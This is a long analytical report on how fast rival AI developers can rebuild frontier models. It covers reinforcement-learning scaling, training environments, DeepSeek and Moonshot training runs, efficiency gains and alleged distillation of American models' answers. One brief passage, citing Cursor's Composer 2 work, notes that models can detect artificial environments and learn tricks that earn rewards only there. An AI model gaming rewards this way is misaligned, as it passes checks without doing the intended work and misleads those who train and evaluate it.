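A tenth of the leader's budget goes from nearly useless to nearly sufficient as the leader moves from the steep part of the curve to far past it. The smallest shares in the table are the least reliable, because Khatri and colleagues excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run from their fits.

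Most developers may never reach the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that it appears only late in training, later than most runs with limited compute get, and that a simpler law fits the earlier part equally well. Under that law, each tenfold increase in compute raises performance by the same number of points, so a rival with a tenth of the budget would always be that many points behind, however much both spent.

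Both laws describe a single model training on a fixed set of problems. Once its model had mastered those problems, a leader with money to spare would add harder ones, allow longer answers or use a bigger model. Khatri and colleagues found that longer answers and bigger models raise the ceiling. A mixture of experts from Meta's Llama 4 family overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A rival with a better base model can therefore make up for having little compute for reinforcement learning.

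The training recipe can matter as much as the budget. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the highest score that training could reach from 0.52 to 0.61, so a rival who did not know this trick could not have made up the difference by training for longer. But MiniMax had already published the trick in its report on M1, and Khatri and colleagues published the rest of their recipe. They also showed how a developer can identify a bad recipe before spending the full budget on it. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run correctly predicted the result at 100,000.

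These forecasts work best for maths. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found them reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but less accurate for programming and planning. Developers were by then spending more of their effort on those skills.

### From maths problems to simulated workplaces

To train a model on a maths problem, a developer needs only the problem and its answer. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks by using tools, needs an environment to practise in. For a software task, this is a computer with the right programs installed, the code to be repaired and tests to grade the repair. The model may take hundreds of actions before it earns a reward, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task.

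*DeepSeek-V3.2* explains how DeepSeek made about 85,000 such tasks, largely by using its own models. For software, it collected millions of bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the changes that fixed the bugs. After filtering these, it had an agent install each program and run its tests. DeepSeek kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing that had worked. This yielded 24,667 tasks, about three times the number of software bugs it had used for R1.

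Another 50,275 tasks required searching the web. One agent picked an obscure subject, explored it and wrote a question with an answer. Several others tried to answer the question, and another agent checked all the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if the original answer was right and all the other attempts were wrong, which removed easy and faulty questions.

For everyday tasks, an agent built the whole environment. It filled a database with information from the web, wrote tools for looking things up, and then wrote a task, a program that solved it and a program that checked solutions. In one example, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, while the limits on spending depend on the price of the hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek discarded any task that its model failed in all 100 tries, which left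 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

Training on these invented tasks also improved the model's scores on three tool-use tests it had not practised, while training only on software and search did not. A developer who wants a generally useful agent therefore needs many kinds of environment rather than a large supply of one kind.

The environments also have to be realistic. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can detect an artificial environment and learn tricks that earn rewards only there. Cursor therefore imitated its own product closely during training, as Rush describes in *A technical report on Composer 2*, but a company without a widely used coding tool would have less to imitate.

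### How DeepSeek trained V4

DeepSeek's training recipe had grown considerably by April 2026. For R1, DeepSeek put one model through a few stages in turn. For V4, its next large model, it trained more than ten specialists separately and then merged them into a single model (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

Each specialist started from the same base model and covered one field, such as maths, programming, agent tasks or following instructions. DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist on examples from its field, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm it had used for R1. It also varied the penalty for long answers to train specialists that did different amounts of reasoning.

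Some tasks, such as writing a good report, have no answer that a program can check. For R1, DeepSeek handled these with a separate model trained to predict people's preferences. It later replaced that model with written lists of criteria, and had the model being trained judge answers against them. Reinforcement learning improved the model's judging as well as its answers, so DeepSeek needed only a small number of human ratings.

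DeepSeek merged the specialists by a method called on-policy distillation. The combined model, the student, writes its own answer to a problem. At every token, training compares the probabilities that the student gave to all possible next tokens with those of the specialists, and moves the student towards the specialist that suits the task. The quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

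where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is specialist *i*, wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist, and D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the student rates "therefore" and "however" equally likely as the next word, while the maths specialist gives them 90% and 10%. Then D_KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, it falls to about 0.04.

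The student gets a correction at every token, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it gets one score for a whole answer. DeepSeek compared the student's and specialists' probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, because looking only at the chosen token, which uses less compute, often made training unstable. A company that sees only the text of another developer's model can't make this full comparison, because it doesn't have the model's weights, as DeepSeek did for its specialists.

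All this needs a lot of infrastructure. DeepSeek built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once, from small containers to complete virtual machines. It records every command so that an interrupted task can resume without rerunning steps that would do damage if repeated.

A crash mid-answer can distort the training. Long answers are more likely to be interrupted than short ones, so if DeepSeek restarted interrupted answers from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to finish and the model would gradually learn to write shorter ones. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model produces it and resumes from the last saved token after a crash.

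DeepSeek does not state what V4's post-training cost. In the company's own tests of agent work, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5. On public agent tests, it was slightly behind the best closed models.

### Why rivals kept up anyway

Amodei was right that reasoning training would become more expensive, but so far the expense has not stopped rivals from building strong models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still releasing strong reasoning models in 2026, as was Cursor, a newer entrant. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the Olmo models, judged that open models remained about six months behind closed ones, even though the three leading American companies had vastly more resources.

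The best evidence for Amodei's view is o3, the first model for which OpenAI greatly increased reasoning training. Open-weight developers took nine months after its release to pass it, compared with 130 days for o1-preview. But the lag did not keep growing, since they matched the best closed models of June 2026 on AISI's hacking tests in about five months.

More efficient training methods are part of the explanation. MiniMax's algorithm reached the same maths score as DAPO in half as many steps, and xAI reported a sixfold efficiency gain for Grok 4. Hobbyists can now do the simplest form of reasoning training. *PocketRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a model with 7 billion weights on a single consumer graphics card. In his essay, Amodei guesses that such gains cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year, but he expects leaders to spend the savings on better models.

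Developers also automated much of the work of making tasks. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research agent whose training data came from a fully automatic process. *QUEST* (2026), from researchers at Ohio State University, gives a complete recipe for training research agents on synthetic tasks. Its largest model came close to or beat closed agents on eight benchmarks. But these agents are narrow, so the result is weak evidence that developers could match a frontier model in general.

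A rival can also compensate for weaker training by letting its model think for longer. A special version of V3.2 scored 2,701 on programming contests, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 2,708, but it wrote 77,000 tokens per problem to Gemini's 22,000. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that thinking 100 times longer brings the same gain as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If the same relation held here, writing 3.5 times as many tokens would make up for doing about one-twelfth as much reinforcement learning. This is only a rough illustration, but it suggests how a developer can match a leader's scores on a much smaller training budget by spending more on computing each time someone uses the model.

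Ord also argues that developers could make the early increases in reinforcement learning only because they started from so little, and that further increases will soon be impractical. That would help followers, because a leader that can no longer multiply its budget by ten loses the easiest way to pull ahead.

Distillation probably helped too. Lambert attributes much of the catching up to it, but expects it to matter less as models learn more from their own attempts and less from a teacher model's answers.

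### What is still slow to rebuild

Rivals can quickly reproduce reinforcement learning on maths problems, as the open replications of R1 showed. Training on programming is also fairly easy to reproduce, because GitHub supplies both the tasks and the tests. Programming is the only field where Lambert expects open models to stay close behind.

Training models for other kinds of work takes longer. Few accounting departments or law firms publish their records, and there is no simple test for whether a long report is good. Each new kind of task needs its own environment and a grader that the model can't exploit. DeepSeek's method of inventing tasks reduces the labour, but it works best where a program can check the result. Lambert also sees a general lack of frontier-quality recipes for adapting open models to specialised work that academic benchmarks don't cover.

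The machinery is slow to build mainly because it requires experienced engineers, a large number of ordinary computers for the environments and enough AI chips for repeated trial runs. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle, since DeepSeek has described its platform in detail. A company that already has the staff and hardware can adopt an improvement soon after reading about it.

Post-training also can't make up for what the base model lacks. Rush reports that Composer 2's reinforcement learning worked better when earlier training had made the base model better at predicting code. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model still knew less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less training compute overall, and proposes more pretraining to fix this.

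## What large pretraining runs require

A developer whose base model is too weak has to pretrain a new one. The basic recipe is public, but the developer can't test a large run at full size first, because the test would cost as much as the run.

### The reproduction of GPT-3

Cottier cited scarce expertise as one reason Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3 with OPT-175B. Meta published its engineers' logbook with the model, so outsiders can see what that expertise involved.

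Meta trained its OPT-175B language model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. About 33 days of continuous training would have been enough, but the run took roughly two months. According to Meta's *OPT* (2022), hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they estimated that it restarted automatically another 70 times or more. After a failure, they ran diagnostic tests, removed the faulty machines and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. In total, they replaced more than 100 machines.

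Training also went wrong when the hardware was working. Developers track a run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss should fall slowly, but OPT-175B's sometimes rose sharply and stayed high. The engineers then went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. At one point they tried a simpler optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights based on the model's errors), but progress stalled and they switched back. OpenAI's paper had described GPT-3's design and settings but offered no guidance on repairs like these.

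### Keeping thousands of chips working

The chips in a cluster split each batch of text and must combine their results before the next step, so one broken chip can stop all the others. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributes 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

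The individual chips were fairly reliable. Meta's 16,384 chips ran for 21 million chip-hours over 54 days, with one interruption for every 51,000 chip-hours, or one in almost six years of running a single chip. At that rate, a researcher with eight chips would have an interruption about every nine months, and a run on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would have one every day. Meta had automated most of the recovery by then. Its staff had to do substantial manual work only three times, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Training OPT-175B had involved almost four times as many interruptions per chip-hour.

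*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts Llama 3.1 405B's training at 30.84 million GPU-hours, equal to 78 days on the whole cluster. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, that would cost about $62 million.

DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months with an eighth as many chips as Meta used for its 405-billion-weight Llama model. V3 used only 37 billion weights per token, while Llama used all 405 billion. DeepSeek also saved memory and time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and it arranged the work so that the chips could keep calculating while they exchanged data. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a jump in the loss.

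### When training becomes unstable

V4's training went less smoothly than V3's, although DeepSeek kept much of the design. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights. In each of its mixture-of-experts layers, a component called the router chooses 6 of 384 small subnetworks, or experts, to process each token. During training, some numbers inside these layers became extremely large, the router seemed to make the problem worse, and the loss spiked. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint helped for a while, but the spikes returned.

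*DeepSeek-V4* describes two remedies. DeepSeek limited certain values inside the experts to between −10 and 10, which removed most of the outliers. It also had the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the network's weights, so a sudden change in the network could not immediately change which experts received the tokens. The second remedy slows training by about 20%, so DeepSeek's software turns it on only after detecting a spike. The software then rewinds training a short way and later returns to normal training. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

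A third problem came from hyper-connections, a technique DeepSeek wanted to use that widens the path carrying information from layer to layer. It had shown promise, but training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. Small amplifications compound from layer to layer. If every layer made the signal 10% larger, it would be about 335 times larger after V4-Pro's 61 layers (1.1⁶¹). DeepSeek therefore required the numbers in the table that mixes the signals to be non-negative, with every row and column adding up to 1. This kind of mixing can't amplify the signal, however many layers there are.

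Moonshot AI wanted to train K2, its model with a trillion weights, using Muon, a new optimizer that helps a model learn more from each token. But Muon made the training of large models unstable. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot added a correction called QK-clip and then pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. DeepSeek later adopted Muon for V4 and still had spikes in another part of the network.

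DeepSeek and Moonshot publish how they fixed failures in their training runs, so the next developer can avoid them. But a larger network or a new design can fail in ways that nobody has described yet, and the developer finds out partway through an expensive run.

### Preparing the data and the design

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for V3. It removed web pages that programs had generated in bulk or from templates, because models trained on too much such text can lose quality and variety. It looked for long documents such as scientific papers, and collected more text in languages other than English and Chinese to cover rarer knowledge. Near the end of pretraining, it added examples of agents at work.

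A newcomer no longer has to do all this work. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train Motif 3, a South Korean model, came from data published by Nvidia. This data includes filtered web text, code, maths and legal documents. Motif's developers still had to decide how to mix the sources, and they changed the mixture continuously during training. Public data makes a respectable base model easier to build, but the leading developers can use it too, along with their own private data.

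The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives another example of how widely the basic skills have spread. It describes a model with 519 billion weights, built in about four months for a South Korean government programme. The developers had a fixed compute budget, so they calculated how many operations it allowed and then divided them between a bigger model and more training text. They also adopted a memory-saving design from DeepSeek. They concede that the result reflects the limits of the budget.

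Developers try out such choices on smaller models first. Before training V3 with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek compared them with 16-bit numbers on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion weights, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens. Moonshot tested K3's layer layout in a model with 48 billion weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds almost the same arrangement in K3, which is 58 times as large: roughly every fourth layer can access the whole text, and the others keep only a compressed summary of it.

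However, small tests can be misleading about which techniques will help a large run. Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models of two sizes with various well-known techniques. Some helped at both sizes and together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Others made the smaller model worse and neither helped nor hurt the larger one, although developers of frontier models have found them very valuable. A rival that can run only small experiments might therefore reject the techniques that matter most in a large run. Published results reduce this danger, but a developer who wants to go beyond them needs enough compute for large tests as well as for the final run.

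### What more pretraining buys

The usual rule of six operations per active weight per token gives the size of each run:

| Model | Released | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
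| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro's pretraining took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3's. If DeepSeek had trained it at the same speed as V3, it would have needed about 7.9 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $16 million to rent. On V3's 2,048 chips, that would have taken more than five months. The rental cost is modest for a large company, but a developer would need a bigger cluster to finish sooner.

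DeepSeek blamed V3.2's weaker world knowledge on too little training compute, and V4's results are some evidence that more pretraining helped. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2, compared with 28.3 for V3.2's base model.

V4 had better data and a new design as well as more compute. A smaller version, V4-Flash, shared many of these improvements and trained on almost as much text. It used only 13 billion weights per token, for a total of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and scored 30.1 on the same test. The three base models were much closer on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, where V3.2 scored 65.5, V4-Flash 68.3 and V4-Pro 73.5. Better methods let the small model do more with less compute in most subjects, but remembering obscure facts seems to require a large model and a large run.

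### Kimi K3 as a test

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token, which makes it hard to spread the work evenly. Moonshot developed a new way of balancing the experts and a new version of the Muon optimizer to keep training stable.

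The announcement doesn't give the number of training tokens or the chips used, so outsiders can only estimate a range for the compute. According to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report, the model uses 104.2 billion weights per token, more than three times as many as K2. The run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, like K2, or about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it used 33 trillion, like V4-Pro. At V3's training speed per GPU, the run would take between 8 and 17 million GPU-hours.

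On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology official, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, among its most advanced, and had used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Chiacu, who reported both claims, got no immediate reply from Moonshot. China's Ministry of Commerce later rejected the distillation claim (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*), and some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for it (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

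Others have repeated Kratsios's claim about chips more confidently than he made it. In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. Kratsios had written "likely" and referred to Moonshot's models in general. Schwartz reports that the US Commerce Department has opened a formal investigation into whether companies like Moonshot are using advanced American chips.

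Which hardware Moonshot used affects what we can learn from K3 about how quickly rivals can rebuild a frontier model. If Moonshot used its own legally acquired hardware, then export controls did not prevent a Chinese company from more than tripling its training compute in a year. If it used GB300s in Thailand, K3 shows how fast Moonshot can move with some of the best American chips, and its next model could take longer if the United States cut off that supply.

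Even K3 may be smaller than the leading American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* repeats a rumour that Claude Mythos Preview has 10 trillion weights, and suggests that Chinese developers had caught up with a generation of models that American companies were already replacing. It projected from the trend in scores on Epoch AI's index that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. Even if the rumour is true, the number of weights does not reveal how much compute a developer used.

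### Efficiency gains shrink the bill

All these costs are specific to a particular date because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. DeepSeek V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, was at least as good and needed less than a tenth of the compute. Sanderson and colleagues warn that the two runs differed in many ways, including the chips, but no plausible correction for these differences would remove most of the saving.

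Developers have continued to reduce the compute that pretraining requires. Moonshot estimates that K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as K2's. DeepSeek trained its next small model, V4.1-Flash, on 45 trillion tokens with 16 billion active weights, which took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's total. Yet *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model is about as good as V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and programming, and 5–10% better on tests that DeepSeek had set aside. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

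*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. By then, no developer would need an enormous cluster to match today's models.

The leading companies may also be using less compute than outsiders assumed. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had contributed the most to the recent growth in ability.

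This is a strong argument against the view that pretraining is an insurmountable barrier. V4-Pro used about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations, and K3 used between a tenth and a fifth if the range above is right. Since 10²⁶ is only an upper limit for most Claude models, the gap must be smaller still. But Kaplan did not give a limit for every Claude model, and still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

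### How long a rival with less compute has to wait

If efficiency rises by a factor of *g* each year, and a rival has 1/*k* of the compute that the leader used for a model, the rival's wait in months is

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\log k}{\log g}$$

Closing a tenfold gap with sixfold yearly gains takes 12 × log 10 / log 6, or about 15 months. If gains are fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, it takes 20 months.

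| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait with a third of the leader's compute | Wait with a tenth | Wait with a thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 13 months | 27 months | 39 months |
| Fourfold | 10 months | 20 months | 29 months |
| Sixfold | 7 months | 15 months | 23 months |

The calculation assumes that the rival starts with methods as good as the leader's and gets every later improvement as soon as it exists. It also assumes that the rival's compute stays the same and that the improvements work equally well in smaller runs. It leaves out the time the final run takes.

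Some of the biggest improvements help large models more than small ones. Sanderson and colleagues put mixtures of experts in this group, along with the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. They estimate that the transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute than earlier designs in the translation systems where Google's researchers introduced it, though older designs can still be better in very small models. If most future gains are of this kind, companies with large clusters will benefit more, and a small developer will wait longer than the table implies.

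### Why the measured lags are shorter

Rivals have usually been four to seven months behind on general tests, much less than the 15 or 20 months that a tenfold compute disadvantage would imply. The simplest explanation is that their disadvantage in a single training run is often smaller than tenfold. A six-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only about 2.4 times if yearly gains are sixfold, or two times if they are fourfold. Kaplan's statement makes such small gaps more believable.

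Rivals also acquire more compute while they wait. DeepSeek tripled the size of its largest disclosed pretraining run in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro, a growth rate of about 2.25 times a year. If efficiency also improved sixfold each year, its effective compute would grow 13.5 times a year, and closing a tenfold gap would take under 11 months instead of 15. With fourfold yearly efficiency gains, it would take almost 13 months.

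A rival's methods may also be better than the leader's. Epoch AI estimated that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculated that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. The o1 figure is little more than a guess, but if it is right, DeepSeek made up for a tenfold compute gap on many reasoning tests in months rather than more than a year. Its base model was unusually efficient.

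Measured lags also start at the leader's release. By then the leader's model may be months old, and the rival is often already pretraining its own.

A benchmark score reflects much more than pretraining, including reasoning training, thinking time and distillation. The formula's waiting time is therefore a better guide to abilities that depend heavily on pretraining, such as broad factual knowledge, than to a model's place in a general ranking.

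### Can a company with a tenth of the compute keep up?

In April 2026, three months before K3, Epoch AI compared AI companies' total compute budgets, including experiments and the cost of serving customers. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Better efficiency closes such a gap only if it helps the poorer company more. If a new method makes everyone's training three times as efficient, the richer company still has ten times as much effective compute. So Epoch AI asked whether each way of catching up helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

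A company with few chips can try to invent better methods than the leaders. It has more reason to try a risky idea that could save a lot of compute, while a leader would lose far more if such an idea ruined one of its huge runs. DeepSeek has produced several important inventions, including GRPO. But testing new ideas takes compute, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, were responsible for the transformer, modern scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that companies with less compute are probably slower to innovate, if anything.

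Rivals can copy the leaders' methods with the help of public hints, gossip and new employees. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a company that understood a new model on the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would keep improving during that time. Copying also hasn't removed the need for research, since MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final runs. Ideas and employees also move from rivals to the leaders. When DeepSeek publishes a remedy for unstable training, both OpenAI and Moonshot can read it.

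Learning from the leaders' models is the only approach that clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI thinks this narrows the gap but probably doesn't reduce the compute needed by a full factor of ten. Overall, it thinks companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

K3 does not refute Epoch AI's argument. Moonshot came close to the best released models but did not overtake them, and it may have had better chips than its legal supply would suggest. The argument is also about competing at the frontier, and a company can fail to do that for years while still matching every frontier model a few months later.

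Whether the delay stays that short depends partly on hardware. Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap in compute has been fairly constant, which would explain why Chinese models have stayed about the same distance behind. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic production limit how many chips Chinese companies can get. Smuggled or rented chips could make up some of the shortfall. The leaders can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research, so they could pull further ahead even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

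## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

A company that can't match the leader's compute can still query the leader's model and train on the answers. If followers have stayed close mainly by doing this, their speed is poor evidence of how quickly they could rebuild a frontier model without those answers.

### What a rival can take at each stage of training

A rival that wants its model to repair software can send thousands of faulty programs to a better model, save the repairs, and fine-tune its own model to predict them token by token. DeepSeek made the small distilled versions of R1 this way, using R1 as the better model.

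CNAS describes three other uses for the better model. It can write synthetic data, such as new faulty programs with tests for reinforcement learning, or explanatory text for pretraining. It can clean data by throwing out junk web pages before pretraining or by finding subtle errors in worked solutions. It can also grade attempts that no simple program can check, and its score becomes the reward.

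Imitating good solutions also makes reinforcement learning more productive, because the rival can start with harder problems than its model could otherwise handle.

An outsider still gets less from a model than its developer does. A developer can train a student model on the teacher's token probabilities, as DeepSeek did when it merged V4's specialists. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba trained small Qwen3 models this way using about a tenth of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning took, and got better results. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't reveal these probabilities.

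### Why developers hide the chain of thought

A student model can directly imitate a chain of thought, which shows the steps leading to an answer. The answer alone, such as 408 for 17 × 24, is enough to check an attempt but shows none of the steps. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that examples without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Google at first let users read Gemini's reasoning but quickly hid it, probably because it feared distillation.

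In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8% (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). Hiding the full reasoning lowered the score by 8.6 points, but the student could still program well. Some of that ability may have come from its earlier training. Dwarkesh, in *What I learned this week*, adds that the tokens in a chain of thought are not fundamentally different from other tokens. A model's visible work on a problem can be useful training material too.

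### The allegations

OpenAI was among the first to complain. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways to collect its models' answers systematically. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's chains of thought, but didn't say who was behind it.

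Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, has published the most detailed accusations. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths and Moonshot for about a fifth. Both mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using tools. DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1%, had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against written criteria, and write acceptable replies to questions that China censors.

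In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
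| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none reported | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count | |

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own, and saved exchanges for training. It counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers that were passed to Claude in one ten-day period. If this is right, anyone who tested Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models through the companies' own services may sometimes have been testing Claude. Testers can avoid this problem by downloading the weights and running the models themselves.

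The US government has also made this accusation. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three US security agencies called distillation "the core" of Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. They also listed which American models each of six Chinese companies had targeted since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

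*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports what Reuters found about distillation in China after reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Reuters concludes that distillation has since spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. Government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

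### The replies

China's government rejects the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. In July, Beijing made a similar accusation against American companies, according to the Deccan Chronicle headline *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

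Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At a meeting in Chengdu that month, they told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Tian calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and says distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic later accused SenseTime itself of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

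Alibaba did not respond to questions from the *Global Times* in June or from Reuters in November. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's answers to its training text, but that statement covers only V3-Base.

The published papers leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. The numbers are harder to check, because Anthropic identified the companies from account records that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It favours export controls, and it argues that its Chinese rivals' rapid progress doesn't show that the controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

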